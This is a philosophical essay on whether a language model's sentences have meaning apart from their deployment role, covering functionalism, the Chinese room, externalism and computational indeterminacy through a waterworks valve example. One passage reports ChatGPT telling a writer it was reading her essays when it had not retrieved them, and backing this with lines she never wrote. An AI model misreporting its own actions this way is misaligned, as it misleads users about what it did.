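# Whether a language model's words have meaning apart from the role it is deployed in

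## What are we asking when we ask whether a model's words mean something?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People read the resulting sentences as statements, answers and reasons, and often act on them. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the sentences have any meaning apart from that use. A sentence from a model may have a definite meaning wherever it appears, or it may have only the meaning that the model's job and surroundings give it. In the second case, the same words from the same model could mean one thing in a hospital and something else, or nothing, in a test.

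Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words to ask different questions. Separating those questions requires some background on how language models work, and then some vocabulary.

### How a model produces a sentence

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a language model as an artificial neural network, made of simple units arranged in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds up the results, transforms the sum and passes it on. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over millions or billions of examples, to reduce the network's errors on a task. A language model is first trained to predict text.

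Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. "The valve is closed" might become four numbers. The model then computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one, given all the tokens so far: P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). After "To be or not to", the token "be" should be the most probable. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Inside the model, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers that represent one token using information from other tokens, so the model can connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

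Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. If asked a question about valves, it may continue with more questions about valves. Post-training changes the weights again. Developers train the model on chosen examples of prompts and good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that helpful and honest answers become more likely. At this stage, the most advanced models also learn to write a reasoning trace, in which they work through a problem before answering. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from the first stage that a model only predicts tokens. Later training optimises for other things, and in any case the task a system was trained on does not fully describe what it can do.

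After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, and one set of them serves many users. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish the model (the function that the weights and the network's design define) from a physical instance (a piece of hardware running it) and a virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation). Physical and virtual instances often don't match one to one, since a single processor handles several conversations in parallel and successive steps of one conversation may run in different data centres. Conversations differ mostly in their input text, including the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions of whoever deployed the model. So one chip could be computing a safety report for one customer and a scene of dialogue for another at almost the same time.

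### One sentence on three occasions

Suppose, then, that the same weights produce the sentence "The valve is closed" on three occasions.

- (a) At a waterworks, a sensor on a valve sends a signal. Software turns the signal into a line of text, and the model, whose job is to report on the plant, outputs "The valve is closed". An operator reads this and sends a crew into the pipe.
- (b) A simulator sends the model the same text, character for character, under the same instructions. No sensor and no water lie behind it. The model outputs "The valve is closed".
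- (c) Someone asks the model for a play set in a waterworks. In the second scene the engineer has the line "The valve is closed".

Obviously a mistake matters more in (a) than in (c). Whether the sentence *means* something different is a harder matter.

### The vocabulary

The *content* of a sentence or internal state is what it is about and what it says, which lets it be true or false. A sentence and its translation have the same content. *Reference* is the relation between a word, such as "valve", and the thing in the world it stands for. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) uses these terms so that every expression that refers has a meaning, but many meaningful expressions refer to nothing. The word "is", for example, has a meaning but does not refer.

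*Force* is what someone uses a sentence to do (assert, pretend, ask, promise), as distinct from its content, or what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives three sentences with the same content but different force: "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut".

The *functional role* of a word or state is what brings it about, what it leads to, and how it combines with others. The narrow role includes only the links inside the system. For the model, this would cover which inputs make "closed" likely and how "closed" makes "no flow" more likely a few lines later. The wide role also includes links to the world, which at the waterworks means links to the valve, the operator and the crew. Philosophers sometimes call a theory built on wide roles "long arm" functionalism.

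A model's *deployment role* is the job people give it, including its instructions, its tools, its users and what they rely on it for. Its *environment* is where its inputs come from and where its outputs go, whether or not the model can detect this. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, treats a model and the prompts, records, tools and sensors active for a task as a single unit, the "arrangement". This suits his aim of explaining when errors get caught. In the valve example, it helps to separate role from environment, since one can change while the other stays the same.

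Another distinction is between *original* and *derived* meaning. Derived meaning is meaning that a thing has only because someone uses or interprets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* points out that the sentence "The Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street" in somebody's notebook is just a pattern of shapes that could in principle mean anything. Original meaning is meaning a thing has by itself, and beliefs are the usual candidates for it. Derived meaning can still be definite, since the notebook sentence would be false if the museum moved. So "Do a model's words have their own meaning?" contains two questions, whether the meaning is definite and where it comes from.

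Machines that produce words with derived meaning are not new. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) mention a bank's form letter and an automatic sign at a railway station, whose words get their meaning from the designers who decided which words would express which data. They argue that chatbots are different, because a chatbot generally has no such data to express and no designer has decided which words should express what. The waterworks model is somewhere in between, because it has data to report, like the station sign, but nobody wrote the rule that leads from the signal to the sentence.

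*Externalism* is the view that content depends partly on facts outside the speaker, such as surroundings, history or community. If so, two speakers could be internally identical and still say different things. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, the rivers on a duplicate Earth contain a liquid that seems like water but has a different chemical makeup, and the word "water" there refers to that liquid.

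*Internalism* is the view that content depends only on what is inside the speaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* puts this in terms of properties of our bodies, such as our brains. On this view, if two speakers are the same internally, what they think and say has the same content, whatever their surroundings.

Some philosophers divide content into a wide part that varies with the environment and a narrow part that does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) describes a dispute over whether the narrow part exists. Jerry Fodor proposed that it is a rule that assigns a wide content to each environment. For the valve, the rule would be something like "whichever valve is at the other end of this line, it is closed". Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that such a rule is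 neither true nor false until someone specifies the environment, and so is not content.

Both views require a boundary between inside and outside, but a model has no physical surface like skin to mark one. In the valve example, the boundary most naturally encloses the weights, the input text and the computation that follows, which leaves the sensor, the simulator and the operator outside.

The main theories differ on what fixes a word's content. In conceptual-role theories, it is the word's relations to other words. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, appeal to the word's history of human use. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that meaning requires the right intentions, which models lack.

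### Four questions in one

When someone asks whether a model's sentence "The valve is closed" means anything, they may be asking what the sentence means in English, what it refers to on this occasion, what it is used to do, or what it shows about the process that produced it.

A competent reader can work out what the sentence means in English without knowing who produced it or where. This standing meaning is the same in all three valve cases, provided that the output is English at all. Matching letters are not enough to make it English. As Stone and Stojnić note, a wave could leave marks in the sand that spell "Spain" without producing a word of any language. They think a model's output does count as words of a language, and that it can do so even if the *system* means nothing by it.

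The English words alone don't determine which valve is meant. That depends on the occasion, which the speaker can be wrong about. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, a doctor looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." His watch has stopped, and the patient he has in mind has swapped rooms with another. The nurse treats the wrong woman at the wrong time but can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Both the doctor and the nurse understand the English. On Stone and Stojnić's reading, the doctor's words picked out a different patient and time from the ones he had in mind, though a philosopher who ties reference tightly to the speaker's intentions would have to describe the case differently.

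Force is a further matter, because a sentence can be true without anyone asserting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who says "It's raining" to test a microphone in a windowless room, when it happens to be raining, has said something true but made no assertion. Whether chatbots ever assert anything is contested. Critics argue that assertion involves deciding to say what one believes, and that models may neither decide nor believe anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) allows the term "quasi-assertion" if that helps, but denies that such conceptual arguments alone show that the result is an inhuman kind of communication.

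The remaining question treats the sentence as evidence, and a clear sentence can be worthless as evidence. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked for help choosing among them. When she grew suspicious and asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them". The English is plain, and "them" clearly refers to her essays. But according to Stone and Stojnić, the system had not retrieved the essays, and it backed up its answer with lines she had never written. They add that we can call the reply false only if we first grant that it has content.

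A true sentence can also be poor evidence. Reynolds compares "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" from a calibrated laboratory test with the same words from a text-only system that produces them because such numbers suit the genre. He says the sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases but is produced differently. At the waterworks, if nearly every line in the plant's old logs reads "closed", a model might output "closed" whatever the sensor sends. It would be right most days, so the problem could go unnoticed.

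People arguing about models often use an answer to one of these questions to settle another. Someone who says "It only predicts tokens, so its words mean nothing" draws a conclusion about the English from a claim about the process. People can just as easily make the opposite inference, that because the sentence about reading the essays is clear, it must describe what happened inside the model.

### What the valve cases test

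Cases (a) and (b) have the same weights and the same input, so the computation is the same, including the probability of each token. If random sampling also picks the same tokens, the output is the same too, and nothing inside the boundary differs. If the content of the sentence still differs, the difference must come from the environment, and internalism is false for this case. An internalist has to hold that the content is the same in both cases and explain what it is.

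The deployment role includes what people rely on the model for, and this would normally differ between (a) and (b), since no one sends a crew into a simulated pipe. To keep it the same, suppose the operator in (b) is a trainee who doesn't know about the simulator and would act on the report just as the operator in (a) does. Suppose also that the plant's real valve is open. The sentence in (b) might then be a false claim about that valve, a true claim about a value in the simulator's memory, or not about anything.

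Case (c) varies the task. We can keep the environment fixed by supposing that the operator in (a), at the same console, asks for a sketch for the staff party. The sensor, the valve and the weights are then unchanged. This comparison is less clean than the first because the request is part of the model's input, so the computation changes along with the task. Internalists and externalists can therefore both accept that the content differs between (a) and (c), so the case does not decide between them.

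The example does test whether a change of task changes the content of the words or only their force. Perhaps the engineer's line has the same content as the report and lacks only the force of an assertion, like the words spoken into the microphone. Or perhaps it has different content, about a valve that exists only in the play. If the plant's own valve happens to be closed on the night of the party, only the first description allows that the actor has said something true about it.

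## Is the mind to the brain as software is to hardware?

The same program produces "The valve is closed" at the waterworks and in the simulator. If the sentence has the same content in both places, the obvious place to look for that content is the program. Philosophers made a similar suggestion about people decades before language models existed, comparing the mind to software and the brain to the hardware that runs it. Software can move from one machine to another, so if content belongs to the program, it should go with the program to any machine and any job.

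### One program, many materials

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam turned the comparison into a theory called machine functionalism. It starts from the machine table, a list of what a machine does in each of its states for each possible input. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* gives the table for a machine that repeatedly counts from one to three. In its first state, an input of "1" makes it output "1" and move to the second state. The same input then makes it output "2" and move to the third state, where another "1" makes it output "3" and return to the first.

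The table doesn't specify what the machine is made of. Anything is in the second state if it is in a state with the right causes and effects. Putnam proposed that mental states work the same way. On this view, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by injury and to cause wincing and a wish for it to stop. An octopus has a very different nervous system from a person, but if it is in a state with those causes and effects, it is in pain.

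Block illustrates the same point with an AND gate, a part that outputs '1' only when both of its inputs are '1'. Engineers can build one from switches and an electromagnet, but they could also use a cat and three hungry mice, where a mouse with cheese counts as '1'. When two of the mice are out and the cat can see both, it strains hard enough on its leash to lift a gate, and the third mouse gets its cheese. With only one mouse in view, the gate stays down, so for the purposes of computation this device is the same as the electrical one.

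Ignoring the material can also give a better explanation. Block borrows an example from Putnam, in which a round peg one inch across won't go through a square hole whose diagonal is one inch. Each side of the hole is only about 0.71 inches, so the peg is too wide. That explanation works for any rigid peg and board, whether wooden or glass. An account of every molecule in one board would be more detailed but would leave out what all the boards have in common.

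Machine functionalism is a claim about how a system produces its behaviour, as well as about the behaviour itself. Block describes two multiplying machines that give the same answers but run different programs, because one works in decimal throughout and the other converts to binary and back. He also imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type in an hour-long conversation. He thinks this machine would have the intelligence of a jukebox, even though it would pass for a person.

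### From marks to meanings

A gate responds to voltages or other physical inputs, not to what they stand for. Block explains how gates can still add numbers by describing a circuit that adds two digits. It sends both digits to an AND gate, which does the carrying, and to a second gate that outputs '1' only when its inputs differ.

| Marks in | Marks out | Numbers they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| '0', '0' | '0' | 0 + 0 = 0 |
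| '0', '1' | '1' | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| '1', '0' | '1' | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| '1', '1' | '10' (binary for two) | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The designer has found a device in which the pattern of marks matches the pattern of sums. Block thinks that evolution and learning have done something similar in the brain. An inner symbol for sharks tends to bring on an inner symbol for danger, so people stay out of the water, even though no single neuron understands what a shark is. (Block assumes that the physics of a device limits which program it runs, which Searle has disputed.) Training could have done the same for a language model, so that "closed" makes "no flow" more likely a few lines later.

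This explains how a machine can do intelligent things. Block admits that it doesn't explain intentionality, the philosophers' word for a state's being about something, and that "there is no account of intentionality that comes along for free". To separate intentionality from intelligence, he imagines particles in a swamp coming together by chance into an exact duplicate of your brain. Connected to the right inputs and outputs, the duplicate could do arithmetic. But Block says it would not be thinking about Bernini when it went through the process that in you is the thought that Bernini vandalised the Pantheon, because no information from Bernini or the Pantheon has ever reached it. A system's intelligence depends on what it can do from now on, but what its states are about depends partly on its past.

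A language model's weights raise the same issue. Someone who copies the file also copies the results of training on human writing, so the copy's history leads back to real valves. If a random number generator happened to produce the same file, it would give the same outputs without that history. On Block's account, that file would have the model's abilities but not its subject matter. So even Block, who defends the computer model of the mind, doesn't hold that a program has content on its own.

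### Does a brain have software?

Block also warns that his title could mislead. Unlike a general-purpose computer, which can run almost any program someone loads into it, the brain has a computational structure that is largely built in.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took this further in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Manufacturers put a lot of effort and energy into making digital chips follow instructions exactly, so the same weights work on any suitable chip, and what a network has learned can outlive every machine it has run on. Hinton proposed giving up this exactness to save power. A network could learn to exploit the quirks of one particular analogue device, even ones nobody has measured. Its weights would be useless in any other device, and its knowledge would die with the hardware. Hinton called this "mortal computation". Brains seem to be like this, since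 one person's connection strengths would be no use to another person's neurons.

A functionalist can reply that this makes a mind hard to copy, but two things could still have the same organisation, and Putnam's theory needs only that possibility. Saying that brains are analogue doesn't help the objection either. As Block points out, a digital circuit also passes through intermediate voltages when it switches, and engineers ignore them when they describe the program. Whether neuroscientists can safely ignore the quirks of neurons in the same way is an empirical question, and they may not be able to.

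Hinton suggests passing knowledge between mortal machines by training a second device to give the same outputs as the first. But Block's two multipliers show that devices with the same outputs can run different programs. By functionalist standards, the second device may therefore be in different states from the first even if it gives all the same outputs.

None of this counts against treating a *language model* as software. Hinton's contrast depends on digital models being separable from their chips, so the analogy, though meant for brains, fits these models better.

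### The layers of a language model

Still, "the software" of a language model could mean several things, and it helps to go through them from the bottom up.

- The chips do the arithmetic.
- The inference code is an ordinary program, written by people, that loads the weights, tells the chips what to multiply and picks each token.
- The weights determine what that code computes for a given text.
- A running instance, physical or virtual, is the model at work.
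- The conversation is the text so far, including instructions and sensor readings.
- The persona is the character that the text presents, such as a helpful assistant or the engineer in the play.

Changing the chips makes no more difference to the content of "The valve is closed" than swapping the electromagnet for a cat. The inference code can't hold the content by itself either, because the same code with different weights might produce French or nonsense. If any layer corresponds to Putnam's machine table, it is the code and weights together. They determine how "valve" and "closed" interact with every other word, but they are the same in all three valve cases.

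The running instance and the conversation supply the particular reading, and the persona separates the engineer in the play from the assistant at the console. But the text and the persona are the same at the waterworks and in the simulator, and no layer, from the chips to the persona, differs according to whether the valve is real or simulated.

### Which layer is "I"?

The layers do matter for the word "I." Suppose the waterworks model writes, "I told you an hour ago that it was closed." "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so we have to know which layer is the speaker to know whether the sentence is true.

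In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the speaker is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. He calls such entities quasi-agents with "quasi-beliefs" so that he can discuss what they seem to believe without first deciding whether the beliefs are real.

Beckmann and Butlin set out his reasons. A model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no single character fits it. Hardware does change, but a conversation can move between servers. If "I" meant the server, then "I told you an hour ago" would often be false, because a different server had produced the earlier message.

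*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* addresses whether something spread over many servers can be real by giving Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart. Computers around the world run the cart, and no single machine contains it, but a customer can put things into it and find them there later.

Sometimes a service switches models in the middle of a conversation, for instance to one that reasons at greater length. Chalmers therefore prefers to identify the speaker with the whole thread, a series of running instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. On this view, "I told you an hour ago" can be true even if a different model produced the earlier message.

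Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting speaker is an illusion, because only the transcript and a similarity of weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this overlooks the numbers a model stores as it processes each token, which later steps can draw on through attention. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They conclude that a speaker lasts as long as one model handles the conversation, and that switching models brings in a new speaker.

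Those numbers do create a lot of connection, but the model computes them all from the earlier text and its own weights, so a server can delete them and recompute them from the transcript. Birch could say that they are the transcript in another form. Beckmann and Butlin could answer that what matters is how the earlier steps influence the later ones, and that a bare transcript leaves most of that out. Counting connections won't settle the dispute, because it is partly about how much inner connection a lasting mind needs.

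Others look for the speaker in the persona. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue, against Birch, that a character in a conversation could plausibly have a mind of its own. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of the exchange and leaves out what makes the question interesting, which is experience.

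A model's "I" may not always refer to the same thing. Beckmann and Butlin mention Murray Shanahan's suggestion that what it refers to can vary with context. When the engineer in the play says "I closed it myself", the "I" is the engineer, not a thread of memory. Whichever layer the speaker is, identifying it tells us who "I" is but not which valve the speaker means.

### The Chinese room

John Searle objected in his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs" that no layer of program, even exactly the right one, could by itself produce understanding or any other state that is about something. In Block's telling, a man who knows only English works in a room full of books, and someone pushes slips of Chinese writing under the door. A blackboard shows the number 17, so he takes down book 17 and looks up the marks on the slip. Following the book's instructions, which depend on what he has already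 written on his scratch pad, he changes his notes, copies out some other marks, pushes them under a second door and writes 193 on the blackboard. The books contain the program of a real Chinese speaker, so the people outside get sensible replies, but the man understands none of the Chinese.

The systems reply is that Searle has looked for understanding in the wrong place. The man may not understand Chinese although the whole system of man, books, pad and blackboard does, just as Bill may never have sold uranium to North Korea although his company has. Searle answered by having the man memorise everything and work in his head, so that there is no system apart from him. Block replies that the other parts are still there, inside the man. He imagines the man doing this as a nine-to-five job. If the Chinese speaker in the program decides to become a magician, the plan has to wait whenever the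 man goes home at five. So two thinkers share one body, and the man can be unaware of the other's thoughts without that showing there are none.

In a language model, the man corresponds to the chips, the books to the code and weights, and the scratch pad to the conversation and the model's stored numbers. The systems reply rebuts the argument that the conversation can't be about valves because chips only multiply numbers, but it doesn't show that the conversation is about valves. Block accepts that we'll credit the room with Chinese thoughts only to the extent that we already find the computer theory of the mind plausible. He also doubts that the Chinese system is conscious. Searle argued separately that aboutness requires consciousness, and if he is right, the room still counts against the theory. Congdon's complaint would then matter for content as well as experience.

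The other well-known response, the robot reply, is to put the program into a robot with cameras and limbs so that its symbols connect with things. Searle answered that this only gives the man more slips of paper, and he can't tell which ones come from a camera. He added that anyone who makes this reply gives up the original claim, because they rely on causal links to the world that are not part of the program.

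I find the second answer much stronger than the first, which repeats the mistake of asking only what the man knows.

The waterworks model already has one such link, the line from the sensor. In the simulator, the model receives the same slips, but there is no valve behind them. Anyone who uses the robot reply to explain the report's meaning must accept that the meaning depends on the line as well as the program.

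### A war and a game of chess

Jerry Fodor made a related point, without raising the question of understanding, in his 1978 paper "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother". One computer simulates the Six Day War, fought between Israel and its neighbours in 1967, and another simulates a game of chess. The programs happen to correspond so closely that the "internal career" of one machine is "identical, step by step" to that of the other. The same state might stand for a tank in the first machine and a bishop in the second. *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (Rapaport, 2015) describes the case, which Georges Rey had suggested to Rapaport.

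Fodor was arguing against procedural semantics, the theory that a word's meaning lies in the procedures a machine carries out with it. In this example, the programs carry out the same procedures but have different subjects, so the procedures can't be what makes one of them about a war.

Rapaport gives two examples of such coincidences. One is a method for analysing X-ray data that, with a few changes, also solves Sudoku puzzles. The other is a story from the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists puzzling over a molecule and thought they were discussing lattice theory, a branch of mathematics. De Bruijn told them the solution in terms of lattice theory, and the chemists took it as an answer about their molecule.

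A coincidence like this would be hard to find for a language model. Words such as "tank" and "bishop" in its input lead to different computations, and a reading that swapped them would soon stop making sense. But these differences can't distinguish the plant from the simulator, because the simulator sends exactly the text that the plant would send. The waterworks and the simulator are a version of Fodor's case that an engineer could build.

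Block discusses a similar problem about numerals. Suppose '1' stands for 2, '2' for 4, '3' for 6 and so on. Addition works as before: '1' + '2' = '3' is still true, because 2 + 4 = 6. The multiplication sign has to mean "multiply and halve", so that '2' × '3' still gives '6' (4 × 6 ÷ 2 = 12, which '6' now stands for). Every true line of arithmetic stays true, and nothing in the calculations shows which numbers the numerals stand for.

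Block's solution, taken from Gilbert Harman, is to count perception and action as part of a symbol's role. People say "two cats" when they see a pair of cats, not when they see four. This rules out the doubled numbers, but it makes the role wide, meaning that it depends partly on things outside the speaker. Putnam's duplicate Earth also supports a wide role, because internally identical speakers on the two planets would have the same machine table but mean different things by some of their words. Putnam later criticised the computer model's treatment of meaning.

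Fodor kept the computer model, on which thinking is computation over inner symbols, and tried to explain what the symbols mean by how they vary with the world. In the version Block describes, an inner sentence means that grass is green if, under ideal conditions, it is among a person's beliefs when and only when grass is green. On this view, computation explains how one thought leads to another, but what a thought is about depends on its links to the world.

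On this division, the weights explain why the model goes on from "The valve is closed" to "so there is no flow", and copying the file preserves that ability on any chip and in any job. But the weights would produce the same continuation for a real valve, a simulated one or one in a script. Copying the file would also preserve Fodor's narrow content, but the operator couldn't learn from that content whether the plant's own valve is closed.

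## Does the physical process settle what is being computed?

In Fodor's case of the war and the chess game, we knew which programs the machines were running, and the question was what made the programs about different things. With some circuits, though, an engineer could measure every voltage and still have two accounts of what the circuit computes. This is a problem for the software comparison, because we can't look for the content of "The valve is closed" in the program unless there is a fact about which program the hardware is running.

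### Two ways to change the computation

Suppose a gate with two inputs and one output gives a high voltage (5 to 10 volts) only when both inputs are high, and a low voltage (under 5 volts) otherwise. Engineers who count high as '1' and low as '0' will call this an AND gate, but nothing in the gate requires that choice. If they count high as '0' and low as '1', the same gate outputs '1' whenever at least one input is '1', which makes it an OR gate.

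| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is '1' (AND) | If high is '0' (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* describes a gate that outputs 5 to 10 volts when both inputs are above 5 volts, under 2.5 volts when both are under 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts for every other combination. To read it as a two-valued gate, we have to group the middle range with either the low range or the high one.

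| Inputs, in either order | Output | If middle counts as '0' (AND) | If middle counts as '1' (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Here '1' always stands for the higher voltages, and only the boundary moves. The boundary can even determine whether a device does arithmetic. Shagrir pairs this gate with another one that, when the boundary is at 5 volts, outputs '1' only if its inputs differ. Together they form Block's adding circuit, in which '1' and '1' give '10', binary for two. With the boundary at 2.5 volts, both gates become OR gates. The circuit no longer adds, because '1' and '1' give '11', binary for three.

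Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir give these problems separate names in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*. *Functional* indeterminacy is about which physical states belong together, as with the middle range. *Interpretative* indeterminacy is about what the grouped states stand for, as when high could be '1' or '0'.

Relabelling can't produce every change that regrouping can. Swapping '1' and '0' turns AND into OR, but it never turns OR into XOR, the function that outputs '1' only when its two inputs differ. If a device can be described as computing either OR or XOR, the difference must come from how its physical states are grouped. The swap leaves some functions unchanged. For example, a gate that outputs the majority value of its three inputs is still a majority gate after the swap.

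Block's doubled numerals were a case of interpretative indeterminacy, and a different reading can also turn addition into multiplication. A machine that takes 1 and 2 and gives 3 seems to be adding, but if each number *x* stands for 2 to the power *x*, it has taken 2 and 4 and given 8, so it has multiplied. Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out that slide rules depend on this. The user adds two lengths, and because the scale is logarithmic, the answer is a product.

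### Swapping two tokens

A language model's network does arithmetic on token numbers, and a table outside the network maps each number to a piece of text. If 87 stands for "closed" and 52 for "open", someone could swap the two entries without changing the network.

When the waterworks sensor now reports "open", the software sends the network 87, and the network produces the same numbers it used to produce for "closed". The operator reads "The valve is open, so there is no flow". The first clause happens to be right, but the numbers for the second still follow it, as they always did. If the person had changed the table only for outputs, the operator would read "The valve is open" every time the sensor reported it closed.

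The network's arithmetic is unchanged in both cases. Someone with a complete record of it, but without the table, couldn't tell from that record alone whether the model had reported an open valve or a closed one. They might work it out as a codebreaker would, by comparing the patterns in the numbers with the patterns of English, but then they would be relying on knowledge of English as well as the arithmetic.

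This is interpretative indeterminacy. Functional indeterminacy is less of a problem for a digital chip, because manufacturers design chips so that voltages don't settle between the high and low ranges. But it could still arise at a higher level. Suppose a researcher finds a unit in the network whose value rises as the reported position of the valve gets closer to fully shut. The unit will seem to follow one rule if the researcher counts values above 0.5 as "closed", and another if the cutoff is 0.9.

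Unlike the labels on a gate, the token table is a file on a computer, and editing it changes what appears on the operator's screen. Calling a high voltage '0' changes nothing about the gate. So the table is only a label if we count the network alone as the machine, but it is part of the machine if we also count the software that displays the text.

### Can the device settle it?

Joe Dewhurst thinks the gates don't raise a problem, because the table of voltages already specifies what a gate computes, and people add the descriptions AND and OR later. Fresco (2021), in *Long‑arm functional individuation of computation*, objects that this makes computations far too specific. Two AND gates in the same phone will have slightly different voltage ranges, so they would compute different things. A gate that ran on water pressure could never compute what an electrical gate does, but Putnam's functionalism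 requires that different materials can run the same program.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids this by ignoring the voltages themselves and asking which inputs the device treats alike. An electrical gate might treat everything from 1 to 3 volts alike and everything from 4 to 6 volts alike. A water gate might likewise distinguish only weak flows from strong ones. If the pattern of inputs and outputs matches, the two gates compute the same thing. Whether to call them AND gates or OR gates is, on his view, a question for logic, one level above computation.

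Fresco replies that scientists do use mathematical functions to explain what nervous systems do. For example, researchers found that a neuron in the locust's visual system multiplies, which lets the insect escape an approaching object at the right moment. It would be odd if the multiplication weren't part of what the neuron computes. I don't think this objection is decisive, since Coelho Mollo can keep the explanation and call it a mathematical model of the neuron. The slide rule also makes his position look more reasonable, because changing its scale can change "multiplies" to "adds".

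Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a device's surroundings help settle what it computes, but only its immediate surroundings. In an animal, these extend as far as the sensory receptors and muscle fibres. If a two-range gate drives a robot arm that moves only when both inputs are high, the gate computes AND.

Shagrir accepts this for the two-range gate but not for the three-range one. Suppose a low output moves the arm by less than 45 degrees, a middle output by 45 to 90 degrees, and a high output by more than 90. If the middle movement counts as moving the arm, the gate computes OR. If only the large movement counts, it computes AND. So the arm's movements, like the voltages, don't settle whether the gate computes OR or AND.

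### Looking further out

Fresco suggests looking beyond an animal's receptors and muscles to the things it deals with. His example is a part of a rodent's brain that receives a hunger signal and a visual signal that food may be nearby. Its output can send the animal to look for food. A hopping mouse probably gains energy only if it forages when both signals are present, so in the mouse this part computes AND. A golden hamster hoards food and may forage when either signal is present, so in the hamster the same part computes OR. On Fresco's account, which of the two it computes depends on what the part has evolved to do in each animal's way of life.

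But if a single signal leaves the part quiet in the mouse and activates it in the hamster, the two parts behave differently, and we can tell them apart without referring to the environment. We could instead suppose that the part sends the same intermediate output in both animals and that the rest of the brain acts on it only in the hamster, but the difference would still be inside the animal.

Fresco argues more convincingly that the visual signal is supposed to come from *seeds*, not from anything that happens to look like a seed. Moving from the signal to the seeds is like moving from the sensor line to the valve. If real things outside a system can be its inputs, the model at the waterworks and the model in the simulator might be performing different computations. On Piccinini's view, they perform the same computation as long as the model's input is the line of text.

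Shagrir instead appeals to content, meaning what a device's states represent. He imagines two people who each use a circuit to add. One circuit would also work as a pair of OR gates if we moved the voltage boundary, and the other wouldn't. We would still say that both circuits compute the same thing, because both are adding. So what a device computes must be the structure behind the task it is performing, rather than every structure its voltages fit. Shagrir argues that what the device's states represent determines which structure that is.

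Shagrir makes the same argument about perception. Suppose a piece of tissue in one creature's visual system detects depth from the differences between the images in its two eyes, and a physically identical piece in another creature detects some property of sounds. He says that if these tasks depend on different groupings of the tissue's states, scientists will describe the two pieces as performing different computations.

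Mark Sprevak argues for content from the opposite direction, by comparing an electrical gate with a water gate. Their inputs share no physical properties, so he thinks the gates can compute the same thing only if their inputs and outputs represent the same thing. Coelho Mollo's answer is that the gates do share a pattern. A more general argument is that tasks such as adding involve content, so the computations that explain them must involve content too. Piccinini's answer is that an explanation doesn't have to use the same terms as the thing it explains.

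If Shagrir is right, though, the software comparison is mistaken, because content helps to determine which program is running and so can't come from the program. He takes the content of an artificial device's states to be whatever an interpretation assigns to them. What the waterworks model computes would then depend partly on how people interpret it.

### Egan's reply

Frances Egan holds that computations are real but that their content is a "gloss". By this she means that facts about what a system's states represent are no part of what makes it perform one computation and not another, although it can be useful to talk about them. (She makes an exception for mathematical content, such as a state's standing for a number.)

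In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir challenges this with a gate attached to touch sensors on the left and right sides of a robot's gripping surface. The gate's output is low only when both inputs are low. In one version, touching a sensor makes its voltage high, so the output is high when something touches either side. We would then explain the arm's movements by saying that the gate computes OR. In the other version, touching a sensor makes its voltage low, so the output is low only when something touches both sides, and we would explain the movements by saying that the gate computes AND. The gate is the same in both versions, so Shagrir concludes that the difference comes from what the voltages represent.

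In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference is causal. The relevant facts are how the gate responds to each voltage and, outside the gate, how the sensors' voltages affect what the device does. She says that once we know all these facts, we don't need to appeal to representation to determine what is being computed.

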